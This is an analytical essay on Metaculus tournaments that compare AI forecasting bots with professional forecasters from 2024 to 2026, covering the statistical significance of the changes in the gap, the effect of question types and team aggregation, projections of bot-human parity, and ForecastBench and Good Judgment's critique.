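After the first tournament there was some reason to expect quick gains, because Metaculus had found specific faults in the bots' forecasts. The bots overestimated how likely events were. Events the bot team gave a 29% chance happened 12% of the time. Metaculus thought bot-makers could correct this fairly easily. The bots were also inconsistent across related questions. For example, the chance that the cryptocurrency market would be worth more than $1.5 trillion should equal the chance of $1.5–2 trillion plus the chance of more than $2 trillion. On questions like these, the bots' two parts added up to 24% more than the whole, compared with 2% for the Pros.

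The Q4 2024 and Q1 2025 results left it unclear whether bots were gaining on professional forecasters. Metaculus titled its Q4 write-up *Bots Are Closing the Gap*, and a reader questioned the title because the improvement since Q3 was not statistically significant. Four months later, Metaculus titled its Q1 write-up *Pro Forecasters Crush Bots*.

After Q2 2025, Metaculus said it could see no trend because the confidence intervals overlapped. It suggested that the bots' true score might have been −15 all along. The four results fit that suggestion well. Their average, weighted by precision, is −14.9, and if the true score never changed, the results would vary at least this much about 31% of the time.

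A change can be statistically significant even when the two intervals overlap. If two results have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the results are about 3.9 standard errors apart, but a difference of 2.8 standard errors is already significant at the 5% level. A better test divides the difference by its own standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. The next table does this using the published intervals. Only the last p-value comes from Metaculus.

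| Change | Points | Standard errors | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 to Q4 2024 | +2.4 | 0.3 | 0.74 |
| Q4 2024 to Q1 2025 | −8.8 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| Q1 2025 to Q2 2025 | −2.3 | 0.3 | 0.74 |
| Q4 2024 to Q2 2025 | −11.1 | 1.7 | 0.09 |
| Q2 2025 to spring 2026 | +18.8 | 4.0 | 0.0001 |
| Spring 2026 to summer 2026 | +1.0 | 0.3 | 0.78 |

None of the changes between the first four tournaments is statistically significant. The drop from Q4 2024 to Q2 2025 comes closest, with a p-value of 0.09, but this overstates the evidence because the drop is the largest of the six possible differences between those tournaments.

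By a rough calculation, which Metaculus did not publish, tournaments with about 95 shared questions in each quarter had an 80% chance of detecting a change in the gap only if it was about 17 points or more. Detecting a 5-point change with the same probability would take about 1,100 shared questions in each quarter. Both figures assume that scores varied as much as in Q2 2025.

### Explanations for the wider lead

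The Pros' lead may not really have grown in 2025, but Metaculus offered two explanations in case it had.

One possible explanation for the professionals' wider lead in Q1 2025 is that the questions changed. Both 2024 tournaments used only binary questions, and Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in Q1 2025. According to Metaculus, the bot team scored −9.8 on binary questions that quarter, −8.7 on numeric ones and −37.5 on multiple-choice. The binary score is between the scores from the two 2024 tournaments, and the 24 multiple-choice questions account for more than half of the total deficit. The new question types can therefore explain almost all of the increase in the lead.

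The new question types explain less of the drop in Q2 2025. On binary questions alone, the bots scored −14.8, compared with −11.3 and −8.9 in 2024, and about half of the drop from the 2024 average remains. But with only 55 binary questions, that remainder is less than one standard error and could easily be chance.

The other explanation is that the Pros improved, through a year of practice as a team and better AI tools. This is plausible, but it is based on the Pros' own impressions. Scoring one unchanged bot against them every quarter would be a better test, because changes to the bot could not explain any growth in their lead.

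Metaculus compared a bot that changed little with the other bots each quarter. This bot, the Metac Bot using OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, came 4th of 55 in Q3 2024, 17th of 44 in Q4, 44th of 45 in Q1 2025 and 82nd of 96 in Q2. Metaculus took this as evidence that the other bots were improving. If so, the Pros must have improved at least as fast to keep their lead.

The Metac Bot using Claude 3.5 Sonnet does not show the same pattern. It came 13th of 55, 42nd of 44, 34th of 45 and 54th of 96, so it moved up relative to the field in each of the last two quarters. There are several reasons why rank is a poor control:

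- New entrants start with zero points, in the middle of the leaderboard. A late entrant that does almost nothing still ranks above every bot with a negative total.
- Metaculus itself ran three bots in Q3 2024 and 42 in Q2 2025. Adding its own bots with newer models would push the GPT-4o bot down even if no outside competitor improved.
- The GPT-4o bot did change. OpenAI updated the model, and Metaculus switched its news source after Q3 and adjusted its prompt in Q1.
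- An unchanged model may get worse at forecasting as its training data ages. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a backtest called Daily Oracle, in which accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years.

The GPT-4o bot fell so far that the best bots probably improved, though Metaculus called this evidence weak. The fall also does not directly measure the gap between bots and Pros.

### The lead nearly disappears

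Metaculus published the next comparison, Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, on 2 September 2026. It covered January to April of that year. The bot team scored −1.25, meaning it gave the actual outcome roughly 99% of the probability the Pros gave it, up from about 82% in Q2 2025.

The improvement of 18.8 points has a 95% interval of about 9 to 28. Measuring from Q2 2025 probably exaggerates the gain, since that was the bots' worst result and may have included bad luck. Compared with the average of the first four tournaments, the bots gained about 14 points, which is still more than four standard errors.

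Metaculus reports better scores in spring on every type of question. Binary rose from −14.8 to −2.5, multiple-choice from −32.9 to −5.0, and numeric from −23.2 to +3.5. Spring had fewer multiple-choice questions, nine of 99, but this change in the mix does not explain the gain. With the Q2 mix of types, the spring score would have been about −1.6.

The bots' lead on numeric questions calls for some caution because some bot-makers had found they could raise their scores by submitting a curve with a spike at every whole number, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". Pros cannot easily do this because they have to draw their curves on a screen. Metaculus converted questions to a different format when it discovered the trick, but any cases it missed would have favoured the bots.

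The order of the forecasts may also have contributed. The bots went last in spring, and if they went first in Q2 2025, some of their improvement came from that change.

The standard deviation of scores on individual questions also fell, from 42 points to about 18. This suggests that the bots and Pros agreed much more often, though easier questions could produce the same pattern, because both teams would be nearly certain of the answer. The smaller spread also makes progress easier to measure. At the spring level of spread, about 200 questions per tournament would be enough to detect a 5-point change.

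The Pros beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions but finished only 1.25 points ahead on average, because many of the bots' wins were larger. A team can win most questions without having better judgement. For example, if the Pros always said 3% and the bots always said 10%, the Pros would gain about 7 points whenever the event did not happen and lose 120 when it did. If such events happened about 6% of the time, the Pros would win 94% of the questions, but the two teams would tie on average.

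### Individuals and larger teams

Individually, the Pros were still clearly ahead in spring. They took nine of the top ten places in a combined ranking, and only two bots, GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas, finished above the lowest-placed Pro. The ten Pros averaged about 23 points per question, while the six bot-team members in the top 20 averaged about 18.

That difference of almost 5 points shrinks to 1.25 when each team combines its members' forecasts, so combining seems to have helped the bots more. A likely reason is that the Pros had already drawn on one another's forecasts.

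In summer, the number of Pros in the top ten fell to six, though they took the first four places. Some of the drop may be luck, since the number of bots had grown from 173 to 274.

In spring, bot teams did best with two to ten members. Teams of that size scored around −2 against the Pros, while the top bot alone scored −4.51. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten, then levelled off at around 50 bots. The summer team of all 274 bots, at −12.08, fits this pattern. When a team's forecast is the median, many mediocre forecasts can outweigh a few good ones, and bots that share a model may also share its mistakes. Near-parity with the Pros therefore applies to a small group of bots that had already done well on other questions.

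### Why a tiny difference is not proof of equality

Metaculus warned that the spring result "should not be confused with a tie". The interval around that result runs from a Pro lead of almost 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2. Whether the two teams can be called equal depends on how large a difference would matter. If only differences of 5 points or more matter, the result is good evidence that the teams were equal, because the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero. If a difference of 2 points matters, the interval is too wide to tell.

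The summer result is not stronger evidence of equality than the spring one, despite its p-value of 0.935. The p-value is high mostly because the average was close to zero, and the summer interval is wider than the spring one, extending more than 5 points from zero. Combining both tournaments gives an average of about −1, with an interval from roughly −4 to +2. The Pros could still have a small lead, but one as large as in Q2 2025 is very unlikely.

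### When bots might overtake Pros

In May 2026, before the spring analysis appeared, *AI Forecasting in 2026* projected that bots would pass Pros around June 2027. That date is later than the spring result would suggest because Metaculus extended a straight line through the scores of individual bots that run a single prompt. The best of these was about 16 points behind the Pros, roughly the difference between the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. The spring bot team combined ten bots, nearly all with more elaborate scaffolding, and no single-prompt Metac Bot made the top 20 in the combined individual ranking.

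In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, Scott Alexander adjusted the projection for scaffolding. Using Metaculus's estimate that good scaffolding is equivalent to nine months of model progress, Alexander put the best individual bots at about 31 points and the Pros at 36. At 0.9 points a month, the bots would catch up in about six months. Some people in the field told Alexander that the nine-month estimate was too low, which would mean the bots catch up sooner.

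Both projections assume that progress continues at the same pace. Alexander also quotes the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will never do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance limits everyone and people are already near the limit. If they are right, the bots' progress should level off around the Pros' score. The bots gained 1 point between spring and summer, while steady progress would have added about 4. The uncertainty in the change is about 7 points either way, so the results of the two tournaments are consistent with either steady progress or a plateau.

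### ForecastBench and Good Judgment's reply

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month, come from data series. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In an extrapolation from the October 2025 results, AI systems match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

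AI systems may have reached parity with superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 and was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. But the p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 0.14 to 0.16, which is weak support for parity because a real human lead could easily produce such results.

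The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would compare on newer questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, made this its main objection in *Not So Fast*. It added that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. It also pointed out that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest on record, are really data questions. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so a high score may partly reflect copying.

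These are serious problems for ForecastBench, but most do not apply to Metaculus's comparison. The Pros there forecast the same questions in the same season, worked together, and kept their forecasts hidden from the bots. Good Judgment praised Metaculus for keeping its human benchmark fresh, and cited its finding that Pros led "by a large margin". That was accurate for the results published by July, but the spring analysis, published less than two months later, put the margin at 1.25 points. Good Judgment's remaining reservation, that Metaculus asks only short-term questions, still holds.

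The two benchmarks also give somewhat different results for what may be the same system. A bot called cassi, apparently from Cassi AI, came 14th in Metaculus's spring ranking of individuals, behind all ten Pros. Its confidence interval was wide, but its rank is a reason to doubt that matching the 2024 superforecasters is the same as matching a current expert team.

### The Metaculus Cup

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, the site's main tournament for people, though they cannot win prizes. In the spring 2026 Cup, two people finished ahead of a bot from the forecasting company Preseen. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compared these placings to exhibition results and did not think they proved that bots were equal to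 human forecasters.

The Cup has only about 50 questions, so a high placing may not last. According to Astral Codex Ten, two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer Cup. So were two of the bots, but Preseen-Chestnut had fallen to about 40th.

Ranks in the Cup also depend heavily on how many questions people answer. A single-prompt Metac Bot came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in spring, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, in the lower half of that group.
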